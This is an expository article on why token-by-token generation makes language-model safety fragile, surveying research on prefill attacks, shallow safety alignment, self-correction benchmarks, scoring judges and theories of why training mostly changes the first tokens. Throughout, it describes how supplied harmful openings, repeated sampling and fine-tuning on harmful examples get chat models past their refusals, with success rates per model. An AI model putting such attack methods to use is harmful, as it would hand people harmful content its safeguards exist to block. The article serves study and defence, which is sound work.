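# Token-by-token generation as a safety weakness in language models, and what human speech repair suggests

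## How a chat model writes a response and where a refusal comes in

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer messages and decline some of them. They write a response one token at a time and cannot delete a token once they have written it.

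Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that a chat model that would normally decline a harmful request tends to continue a harmful answer once part of it exists. Writing in order and the model's training may both contribute to this, and researchers disagree about how much each matters. Human speakers also produce words in order and cannot unsay them, yet they routinely break off and correct themselves. This raises the question of what determines whether a model stops a response that has begun badly.

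### One token at a time

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then draws a word at random with those probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that ends the response.

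This is autoregressive generation: each new token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens written so far. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response y, the probability of the whole response is a product with one factor for each position t:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the toy example, the chance of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

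This formula is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over texts, including one in which a refusal follows every harmful opening, so it does not imply that a model must finish what it has started. But autoregressive generation cannot return to a shorter text, because every step adds a token. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the process as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state to state, where each state is the prompt plus the text so far.

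Developers can make the draw more or less random by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. At ordinary settings the model will still occasionally draw an unlikely first token, which is one way a response can begin badly without anyone interfering.

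### What a bad start commits a model to

In a harmless example, a user asks whether 91 is a prime number, and the model samples "Yes" as its first token. The response might continue as "Yes, 91 is prime. No number except 1 and 91 divides it evenly." or as "Yes, 91 is prime. Wait, 7 times 13 is 91, so it is not." The same loop produces both responses, and both start with the same mistake. The second response corrects the mistake but leaves it in the text.

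A response that begins harmfully can also go one of two ways. The model may write more harmful text (a harmful continuation), or it may stop and decline to go on, leaving the earlier text in place (a mid-response refusal).

Researchers sometimes say that the opening "commits" the model, meaning that existing text affects what follows. The word conflates three different facts: the reader may already have seen the text, the text remains in the model's context (the input from which it computes every later token), and the model may tend to continue in the same direction.

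The service decides whether users see a response while the model is still writing it. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, a guide for software developers, the company's interface by default generates the whole output before sending any of it. With streaming switched on, users see the text as the model writes it, so they don't have to wait for long answers to finish. But the service can then no longer discard a bad draft without the user having seen part of it. OpenAI warns that partial text is harder to moderate, and the moderation scores developers can request arrive only after the output is complete.

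The text's presence in the context, however, is part of how the model works, and it has an effect by itself. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own previous turn and then asked a different question. The earlier answer shifted the odds of the later one, although no instruction in the conversation required the two answers to agree.

The tendency to carry on matters most for safety, and the design does not settle it. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Some services remove the least likely tokens before the draw, but otherwise the model can write a sentence such as "However, I cannot help with this" at any point in any response, though it cannot delete what it has already written. How often it does so depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A failure to stop is therefore learned behaviour, or at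 least behaviour that training has left in place.

Experiments with ordinary mistakes support this reading. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so ignorance cannot explain the mistakes they identified. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar gap between the errors that models catch in outside text and those they catch in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text prompted corrections. The paper links the gap to training data with few examples of a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it.

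Models also correct themselves without such help, though not reliably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took correct worked solutions, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model fixed the error in 27% of cases. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested sometimes recovered, but success rates fell by an average of 78.1 percentage points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 points for larger ones. The second figure excludes R1, a model trained to reason at length, which recovered far better than the rest.

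By contrast, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) attributes snowballing errors to decoding, the repeated choosing of tokens, and not to training. In its experiment, which held a model's weights fixed, the model's own text led to further errors, and this effect was stronger in larger models. This is good evidence that the text is a cause, but weaker evidence that training is not, because an experiment on fixed weights cannot show what different weights would have done.

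*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that models make more mistakes when their history contains mistakes, and that making the models larger did not fix this. But with Qwen3 models that had "thinking" enabled, meaning they write out their reasoning before they answer, accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models also generate one token at a time, so token-by-token generation may contribute to the effect but cannot be enough to cause it.

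It is less certain how far any of this applies to harmful answers. A harmful answer may contain no false statements, so there may be no error to detect, and the remedy is a refusal instead of a correction.

### Where refusals come from

A refusal is a response, or part of one, in which the model declines a request. The model generates it in the same loop as any other text, and learns to refuse mostly in two stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. As Jurafsky and Martin describe the sequence, developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they then show it instructions paired with written responses, some of which are refusals, and adjust the weights so that each token of the written response becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In preference training, they supply two responses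 to the same prompt, one that people or another model preferred and one that they rejected. An algorithm makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which adds information about what the model should avoid writing.

This scheme gives the model few examples of refusing partway through a harmful answer. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the reference text, never from a bad start of its own. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that people do not naturally write examples that give part of a harmful answer and then decline. Training on the model's own responses does little to fill the gap, because once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful opening that training would penalise. Qi and colleagues use the term shallow safety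 alignment for safety training that changes behaviour mainly over the first few tokens.

Refusals can be very uniform in how they open, and whether those opening words appear can strongly affect the rest of the response. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. A Gemma model from Google began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases.

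A service can also use a classifier, a second program that checks the text, to stop a response partway through, even when the model would have continued. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these cases separately from refusals that the model itself writes.

### Who writes the first words

A chat looks like an exchange of messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a popular software library, explains how special tokens mark where each message begins and who is speaking. The tokens that open the model's turn form the assistant header. Leave them out, and the model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it. (Some models use no such tokens.)

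Software can also put text after the header, at the start of the model's response. This text is called a prefill, and the model continues from it as though mid-sentence. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. The software supplies the opening bracket and the label "name", and the model fills in the rest.

Developers had good reasons to use prefills. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommends them for skipping introductory remarks, fixing the output format and keeping a role-play character consistent. The company's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, lists other past uses, including resuming an interrupted response and getting around unnecessary refusals. It also says that Claude models from version 4.6 onward no longer accept a prefill on the final turn. People who run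 an open model on their own computers can still use prefills there.

Prefills are useful in research because they let an experimenter fix the beginning of a response and observe how the model continues. This works because the network's computation depends on the tokens in its input, not on who typed them. However, a prefilled opening may be one that the model would almost never produce itself, and the model may behave differently after such an opening than after a bad start of its own.

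### Counting failures

Most experiments on this subject report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attempt to get past safety training yields a harmful response. Computing it requires a set of harmful requests and a human or automatic judge to label the responses. Qi and colleagues, for instance, used their 330 instructions with GPT-4 as the judge.

Whether a test finds a model unsafe depends partly on how many responses the experimenter samples. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response to a certain request, an experimenter who samples one response will probably record the model as safe. One who samples a hundred independent responses, and records the model as unsafe if any of them is harmful, has a 63% chance of recording it as unsafe. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* similarly points out that one refusal shows only that one sampled response was safe. It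 proposes measuring "harmful reachability", the total probability of harmful continuations within a set number of tokens. Nobody can calculate that over every possible text, so the method estimates it from a limited tree of likely continuations.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like these. Suppose a new method scores 65% and an old one 40%. The gap means little if one team counted single responses and the other kept the best of many, just as a medical trial would mean little if it compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Even when both teams measure the same quantity, their judges may label responses inaccurately.

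Mid-response refusals are especially hard to score. Some automatic judges search for set phrases. A judge that searches for "I cannot" would pass a response that gives half of a harmful answer and then declines, but one that evaluates the whole text might well fail it for the harmful half.

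## Experiments that start the response for the model

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that the first words of a response can affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. Some prefills could get a chat model to comply, and prefilling an apology could get a base model to refuse even though it had no safety training.

### Swapping the first words

The researchers first tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on their 330 harmful instructions. Without a prefill, the Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma model to 85.4%. When the researchers began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Shorter openings had a smaller effect, and after "I apologize" alone, both models still gave harmful responses about 14% of the time. Safety training played no part in these results. A base model continues a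 refusal because it has learned from ordinary text that people who decline usually keep declining.

Safety training can take a shortcut by making a model look safe just by raising the probability of a few refusal phrases at the start of the response, because the base model can already write what follows them. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals have uniform openings, as one would expect if training had taken this shortcut.

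For the reverse test, the researchers generated harmful answers with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They put the first few tokens of each answer at the start of a chat model's response and let the model continue. The chat model had refused almost all of these requests when it wrote its own first words. As the researchers supplied more tokens, the attack success rate rose from near zero to a little over 50%. Even at the highest rate, nearly half of the attacks failed.

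### Measuring how far training reaches

To find out whether training really takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the chat model gives each possible next token v the probability P(v) and the base model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

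D(P ‖ Q) = ∑ᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.9 × log 3 + 0.1 × log(1/7), or about 0.79 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical.

The researchers gave the base model and the chat model the same request and the same first part of a harmful answer, then measured the divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. If the chat model had learned to break off at any point, it would have kept giving refusals more probability than the base model did, and the divergence would have stayed high. The term "shallow safety alignment" comes from this finding.

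Some of that decline would probably occur anyway. In the middle of a phrase, grammar often leaves only one or two plausible next words, so any two competent models will make more similar predictions there than at the start of a response. But grammar doesn't fully explain the decline, because training can raise the later values. Qi and colleagues showed this by training a model on responses that begin harmfully and then refuse.

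They also undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by training it further on 100 harmful examples. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few positions, which fits the idea that its safety depended mainly on them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a slightly earlier survey, had suggested that models fail to recover from an agreeable opening because safety training alters only a short stretch of early tokens.

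Later results are mixed. *SafeCOMM* (2025) found the same early peak in models adapted for telecommunications, whose predictions converged on those of the unsafe base model after a few tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead measured how much less likely each token of a known harmful response became after training. They gave standard preference training to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Between the 20th and the 100th token, log probability fell by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. Standard preference training can therefore affect tokens well past the opening. It did not make the models safe, since harmful openings still succeeded in 34% to 60% of cases, down from 82% to 89% before training. One likely reason is that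 a model can assign a low probability to one harmful sentence and still write another with the same content.

Researchers have also repeated the KL comparison on models they trained to reason about safety before answering. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the divergence stays high through both the reasoning and the answer on safety questions, and stays low on general questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that marks its decision. The difference between its trained and untrained versions spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. In that design, training has made the decisive passage later and longer, but the model's behaviour after the decision may depend on it as much as older models depend on their first words. A high divergence also shows only that two models differ at some position, not that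 either would refuse there.

### Newer models and models that reason

Qi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, the newest from December 2025. In their most informative comparison, they wrote text that imitated the first thoughts of a model that had decided to help, and tested it in two places. The text raised the average attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's message, and by 35 to 41 points when placed at the start of the model's response. Because the wording was the same, the difference must come from where the text stood relative to the assistant header.

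Larger models were not reliably safer, and in most of the open families they did worse than smaller ones. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) also found the weakness in every major family of open models they examined.

Many recent models can write private reasoning before the answer or skip it. Li and colleagues tested both modes and found that reasoning helped. With a strongly worded opening on a standard set of harmful requests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses 35.2% of the time without reasoning and never when it reasoned first. In reasoning mode, the supplied text goes at the start of the reasoning, so the model has a long stretch of text in which to change course before it answers. Across all 32 models, however, reasoning lowered the success rate of these openings by only 5.8 percentage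 points on average.

A bad start in a model's reasoning can also lead to an unsafe answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request. Most of the models that continued the reasoning were small ones that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table gives the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

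| Model continuing the reasoning | No supplied opening | Opening from the least safe model (Qwen 1.5B) | Opening from the safest DeepSeek model (Qwen 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 14 | 13 | 51 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 36 | 21 | 64 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 58 | 45 | 71 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 68 | 48 | 69 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72 | 35 | 74 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95 | 77 | 84 |

The 32B model, the safest of the DeepSeek group without a supplied opening, lost half its score after an unsafe one, while the least safe model more than tripled its score after a safer one. So models commit to safe openings as well as unsafe ones, as base models did with the apologies that Qi and colleagues gave them. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in the last row, was safer than either source of openings, and both openings lowered its score. A supplied opening can therefore make a model less safe just by being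 worse than what the model would have written.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models from late 2025, and the results varied widely. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from under 2% to over 75% for both Gemini 3 models, and from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, through its feature for completing a partial answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%, and GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%. The GPT-5.2 result is weak evidence about openings because the service has no documented prefill feature. In such cases, the researchers sent the text as a message from the assistant, which a service may treat as a finished turn and not as the start of the next response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did support prefills, so its result is better evidence that a commercial system can resist a bad opening, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the resistance comes from the model's weights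 and how much from other safeguards. Later Claude models do not accept prefills, so outsiders can no longer run this test on them.

### How often models recover by themselves

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how often models turn away from a harmful answer already begun, rather than how often an attack succeeds. They took 500 pairs of a harmful request and a harmful answer, and gave the model each request with the first 10, 20 and so on up to 80 tokens of the answer, as if it had written them itself. The input included no instruction to reconsider. At each length they sampled 20 continuations of at most 32 tokens, and GPT-4o judged whether each one turned away from the harm.

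The ten open models tested varied widely in how often they corrected themselves. Averaged over all the lengths, Llama3-Instruct 8B did so in 96% of continuations, Phi-3 Small in 89%, Llama2-Chat 7B in 62%, ChatGLM4 9B in 39%, and Vicuna 7B, which had no specific safety training, in 15%. Within the Qwen2 family, the rate was 85% for the 7B model and 18% for the 72B model. All of these models generate text one token at a time, and the Qwen2 models share a basic design, so token-by-token generation cannot explain the spread. Differences in training are the obvious candidate, although the benchmark does not identify which differences matter.

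Longer openings made recovery harder for some models. ChatGLM4 corrected itself 56% of the time after 10 tokens, well above its overall average. Llama2-Chat and Vicuna got worse at first as the openings lengthened, then improved. Xu and colleagues suggest that the improvement may occur because a longer harmful text is easier to recognise as harmful, or because some models finish the harmful part and then add a warning, which would hardly be a useful recovery. Because of its 32-token limit, the benchmark also misses models that correct themselves later.

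*Self-Correction Bench*, which covers mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning instead of harm, places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, much as Li and colleagues did with their text. It found a blind spot for errors in the model's own turn, including in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 41.4% lower when the error was in its own turn than when it was in the user's message, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 52.5% lower. If models handle harmful text the same way, a model could recognise a passage as harmful when a user presents it and still continue the passage when it appears in the model's own turn.

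### What the judges count

The measured failure rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat can depend heavily on the details of the test. *From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that forced openings succeeded against it 27% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, it failed to correct itself in 38% of continuations. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, longer harmful openings raised the chat models' failure rate above 50%. These figures do not conflict, because the three teams used different requests, openings and definitions of failure.

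Scoring by stock refusal phrases can overcount harm, because a response without such a phrase may only be confused, evasive or off topic. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, first counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack. A revised version also required a model judge to find the response harmful, and the original rates were two to three times higher than the new ones. A second, larger judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels. Kumar and colleagues' judge did better, agreeing with people on 93% of 200 responses. With an error rate near 7%, a gap between 34% and 60% is safe to interpret, but a gap of two or three points may come from the judge's errors.

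With mid-response refusals, the scoring rule can decide the result. One widely used method, StrongREJECT, has a judge rate how specific and how convincing a response is and whether it refuses. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out, the score is

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Here refusal is 1 if the judge decides the model refused and 0 if not, and the other two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives most of a detailed harmful answer and then declines to finish. The score is 0 if the judge calls that a refusal, but may be close to 1 if it doesn't. Neither score shows that the model both gave harmful detail and then stopped.

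Newer schemes record the two facts separately. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a study of whether refusals survive very random sampling, the judge records whether the response began to supply the requested content before declining, and how much of the request it fulfilled overall. An agreeable phrase such as "Sure" does not count as content. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, scores whether a response makes the harm seem legitimate and, independently, whether it helps someone carry it out. A response that condemns an act but still explains how to do it passes the first test and fails the second.

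Private reasoning raises the same problem. Peng and colleagues judged only the final answer, while Li and colleagues counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the answer was. In their test of nine reasoning models with a strongly worded opening, 16.6% of final answers were harmful, compared with 32.5% of whole responses. The right number depends on who can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model can read all of it, so a refusal that follows harmful reasoning doesn't keep the harmful content from them.

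A judge who reads a forced opening along with the model's continuation may count the experimenter's words against the model. Struppek and colleagues therefore showed their judges only the request and the text the model generated. They also counted an attack as successful only if two different judges both found the response seriously harmful.

### From supplied openings to the model's own

Nobody supplies the first words in most conversations. How much a forced opening reveals about ordinary use depends on two quantities, which the rules of probability keep separate. If x is the request and o stands for each possible opening of a certain length, then

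P(harm | x) = ∑ₒ P(o | x) × P(harm | x, o)

An experiment with a prefill estimates the last factor, the chance of a harmful continuation, for one chosen opening. It doesn't measure P(o | x), the chance that the model would write that opening itself. Suppose a model writes an agreeable opening once in a thousand responses and then continues harmfully half the time. The failure rate would be 50% in a test that forces this opening, but a user who asked once would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting harmful text this way.

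Rare openings matter mainly because people can sample a model repeatedly. Qi and colleagues argue that shallow alignment explains why earlier researchers could get harmful answers just by sampling many times at varied settings, since eventually a response starts without the usual refusal phrase. In a more recent baseline test, Struppek and colleagues gave their models each of 179 harmful requests 115 times without supplying an opening, the same number of tries as when they supplied one. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 2025 update of R1, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. This result does not show that an unlucky first token caused the harmful answers. The model may have complied because it did not treat the request as one it should refuse, in which case there was no opening that needed correcting.

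It is also unclear whether a model recovers better from its own bad starts or from supplied ones. Its own may be harder to escape, since they tend to occur on requests it was already inclined to answer. *Self-Correction Bench* gives some support for this from outside safety research. It presented models with errors they had made and left uncorrected, as if a user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. By contrast, the models could easily recognise many of the inserted errors in a user's message. On the other hand, openings from another model may pull a response further off course than anything the model would write itself, as happened with Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

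Peng and colleagues' table contains a partial check. Two of its models also continued from reasoning they had written themselves, and their scores hardly changed, going from 14% to 13% for the smallest model and from 72% to 74% for the 32B model. The formula predicts this, because continuing from an opening sampled from the model's own distribution amounts to ordinary sampling. These averages don't show how likely the model is to stay harmful after a harmful opening. Measuring that would require selecting harmful openings the model had written itself, restarting it from each one many times, and counting how often it changes to a safe response.

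## A theory of why safety training changes mainly the first words

A model can learn to recover from a bad start only if its training favours recovery. Qi and colleagues informally attribute shallow alignment to a lack of such training, because demonstrations rarely show a recovery and a model that reliably opens with a refusal has almost no bad starts of its own to learn from. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, another program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a model already opens with a refusal in 999 of every 1,000 responses to harmful requests, and recovers from 1% of its bad starts. A training run that samples 10,000 such responses will contain about ten bad starts and probably no recovery to reward.

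This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An example refusal can be hundreds of tokens long, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all of them, so it is not obvious why the first few should matter so much more than the rest.

### Why predictable tokens teach little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the difference to how predictable the later tokens are. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε above zero, there is a position τ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that base models have this property on the responses in safety training data, both refusals and harmful answers. Under this assumption, after "I cannot help with", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal with high probability.

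Training reduces a loss, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and a token with a small gradient hardly moves the weights. The loss changes with the correct token's logit at a rate of size 1 − p, which is 0.9 when the token has a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.99.

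The proof extends this to all the logits at once. If pᵢ is the probability of token i and zⱼ is the logit of token j, the rate of change of pᵢ with respect to zⱼ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i and j are the same token and −pᵢpⱼ when they differ. Put these rates in a matrix A, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of their squares. The eigenvalues of A all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their plain sum, which is 1 − ∑ᵢ pᵢ². At positions after τ, one token has a probability above 1 − ε, and therefore

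‖A‖² ≤ 1 − ∑ᵢ pᵢ² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If a constant C limits how fast the logits change with the weights, the probabilities change at a rate below C√(2ε). Dividing by p to get the gradient of log p gives a limit for each late token:

‖∇ log p‖ < C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

Late tokens therefore contribute little to the first update. But all positions share the same weights, so an update caused by early tokens could still alter the late predictions. The bound on the probabilities also limits this effect, because a change in logits has little effect on softmax probabilities when one token dominates. For example, if only two tokens are possible, raising one token's logit by 1 lowers the other's probability from 0.50 to 0.27, but only from 0.99 to 0.97.

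Lyu and colleagues then repeat the argument for each later update, accounting for late tokens becoming slightly less predictable each time. They prove that late tokens contribute little throughout training, and that the late predictions end up close to the base model's, if the updates are small enough and the model's predictions vary smoothly with its weights.

The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that works directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO gradient contains the same token-by-token terms for each response, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. If the late tokens of both responses are predictable, the same limit applies to each.

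### How well the assumptions hold

Lyu and colleagues checked the central assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They call this evidence for a "soft analogue" of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are acceptable.

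That is a fair description of language, but it doesn't justify the bound. When a token's probability is 0.5, the rate of change for its own logit is 0.5, a little over half the rate at a probability of 0.1. A long refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones, and in the worst case the contributions of the late tokens would add up. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat has 325 tokens.

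The requirement of small updates causes another difficulty. If ε = 0.01 and the late predictions may change by at most 0.1, the theorem's condition on the learning rate limits how far the weights can move in total. If the early logits are about as sensitive to the weights as the late ones, no early probability could rise by more than about 0.33 over that distance. This is too little to turn a rare opening into one that a model uses almost every time. The paper assumes success at the early positions, so it doesn't show that both halves of shallow alignment can occur under its conditions.

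Real training can also have effects that the theorem doesn't describe. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, training greatly lowered the probability of harmful tokens well past the opening.

The underlying mechanism has better support than the exact theorem. When Qi and colleagues undid a chat model's safety training with harmful examples, they found that the loss and the size of the gradient were both much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. This training went in the opposite direction, from refusing to complying, but as predicted, the surprising tokens at the start produced most of the learning signal.

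Lyu and colleagues tested another prediction, that a model will extend a harmful passage wherever it occurs. They inserted short harmful passages at random points in refusals and had Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continue. More than 75% of the attempts succeeded, but this figure probably overstates the harm, because the test counted any continuation as a success if its next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase. The result shows that the weakness extends beyond the opening, but it also complicates the idea that a model stays consistent with what it has already written. A long refusal should have committed the model to refusing, yet a few harmful tokens often outweighed it. The model seems to continue the most recent text more than the response as a whole.

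### Learning where harm is decided

A refusal can be hard to predict word by word and still be certain to remain a refusal. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, builds a theory on this second kind of certainty. Let Eₜ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might complete it. For training that reduces expected harm, the gradient from position t is the average, over the texts the model might have written so far, of

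Cov(Eₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities vary together as the next token varies. Suppose that expected harm is 0.9 if a response begins with "Sure" and 0 if it begins with "I cannot". The opening changes expected harm a lot, so the gradient there can be large. If expected harm later stays at 0.9 whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing about safety from that position. Young calls the last position that can affect the harm score the "harm horizon", and proves that tokens beyond it contribute nothing to this gradient.

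This avoids the problem with the measured probabilities of 0.5. A model may be unsure whether to continue a refusal with "help" or "assist", but if both lead to a safe response, the choice doesn't affect harm. The formula also makes the informal explanation exact, because it averages over text the model writes itself. A bad start that occurs once in a thousand responses gets a thousandth of the weight.

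The horizon also depends on how the score treats partial harm. If any harmful passage counts as a complete failure, a model that has written one cannot improve its score by stopping. If each further harmful detail makes the score worse, stopping partway still improves the score, so the horizon lies later in the response.

Young concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. This conclusion holds only where later tokens make no difference to harm. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, Llama3-Instruct 8B nearly always changed course after a harmful opening, so tokens well into its response could still affect the outcome. Young's more general result allows for such cases, because the gradient at a position can be larger the more the token there tends to change expected harm. The derivation also assumes that the model learns from its own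 responses, whereas DPO usually uses a fixed set that can include harmful answers the model would rarely write.

*ShallowDefend* provides a useful test of Young's theory. As the theory would suggest, training changed the model most around the decision that comes before the reply, rather than at the very first tokens. Overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. If position alone determined what a model learns, the change would have stayed at the first tokens even when the decision was moved.

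Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, do focus mainly on position. They argue that the training signal weakens along a response because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier ones, while early tokens influence everything that follows. Their argument is heuristic, and it is hard to reconcile with the late peak in *ShallowDefend*. Also, in a transformer, the type of network behind current chat models, a late token's loss passes through the same number of layers as an early token's.

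In their experiments, they lowered the logits, at every step, of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. This cut the success rate of four-token harmful openings against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. Safety training had apparently also changed the model's predictions after the opening, but too weakly to stop it from continuing the harmful answer until the differences were amplified. Because positions share weights, training can cause changes beyond the horizon, but Young predicts that these will not make a model more likely to recover. The result counts against that prediction, though a four-token opening may be too short to reach the horizon.

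DPO has a further reason to stop early. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, examine the factor that multiplies its gradient. Let m be how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, and let β be a setting that the developer chooses. The factor is

1 / (1 + e^(βm))

The training signal starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when βm reaches 3. Because m is a sum over whole responses, large changes to a few opening tokens can remove most of the signal before the later tokens have changed much. This requires no assumption about how predictable the later tokens are.

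The training data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, truncated preference data at various points and trained models on what remained. They found that the signal separating preferred from rejected responses is often in the early tokens. This would favour shallow learning even if the training algorithm treated all positions alike.

### Why a response stays on its course

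Other theories describe how a trained model behaves once it has started to write, rather than what it learns. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) treats a model's output as a mixture of safe and harmful responses that become easy to tell apart within a few tokens. Suppose 99% of responses are safe, but a certain opening is 10,000 times as common among harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, a response with that opening is about 99% likely to be harmful. The paper calls the short stretch in which the outcome becomes settled a "critical window".

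If developers add training examples that begin harmfully and then refuse, that opening also becomes common in safe responses, so it no longer determines whether the rest of the response will be harmful. The mathematics also covers diffusion models, which typically produce an image by gradually removing noise rather than writing tokens in order. Sudden commitment is therefore not unique to token-by-token generation, although in a chat model the order of writing determines where in the response the window falls.

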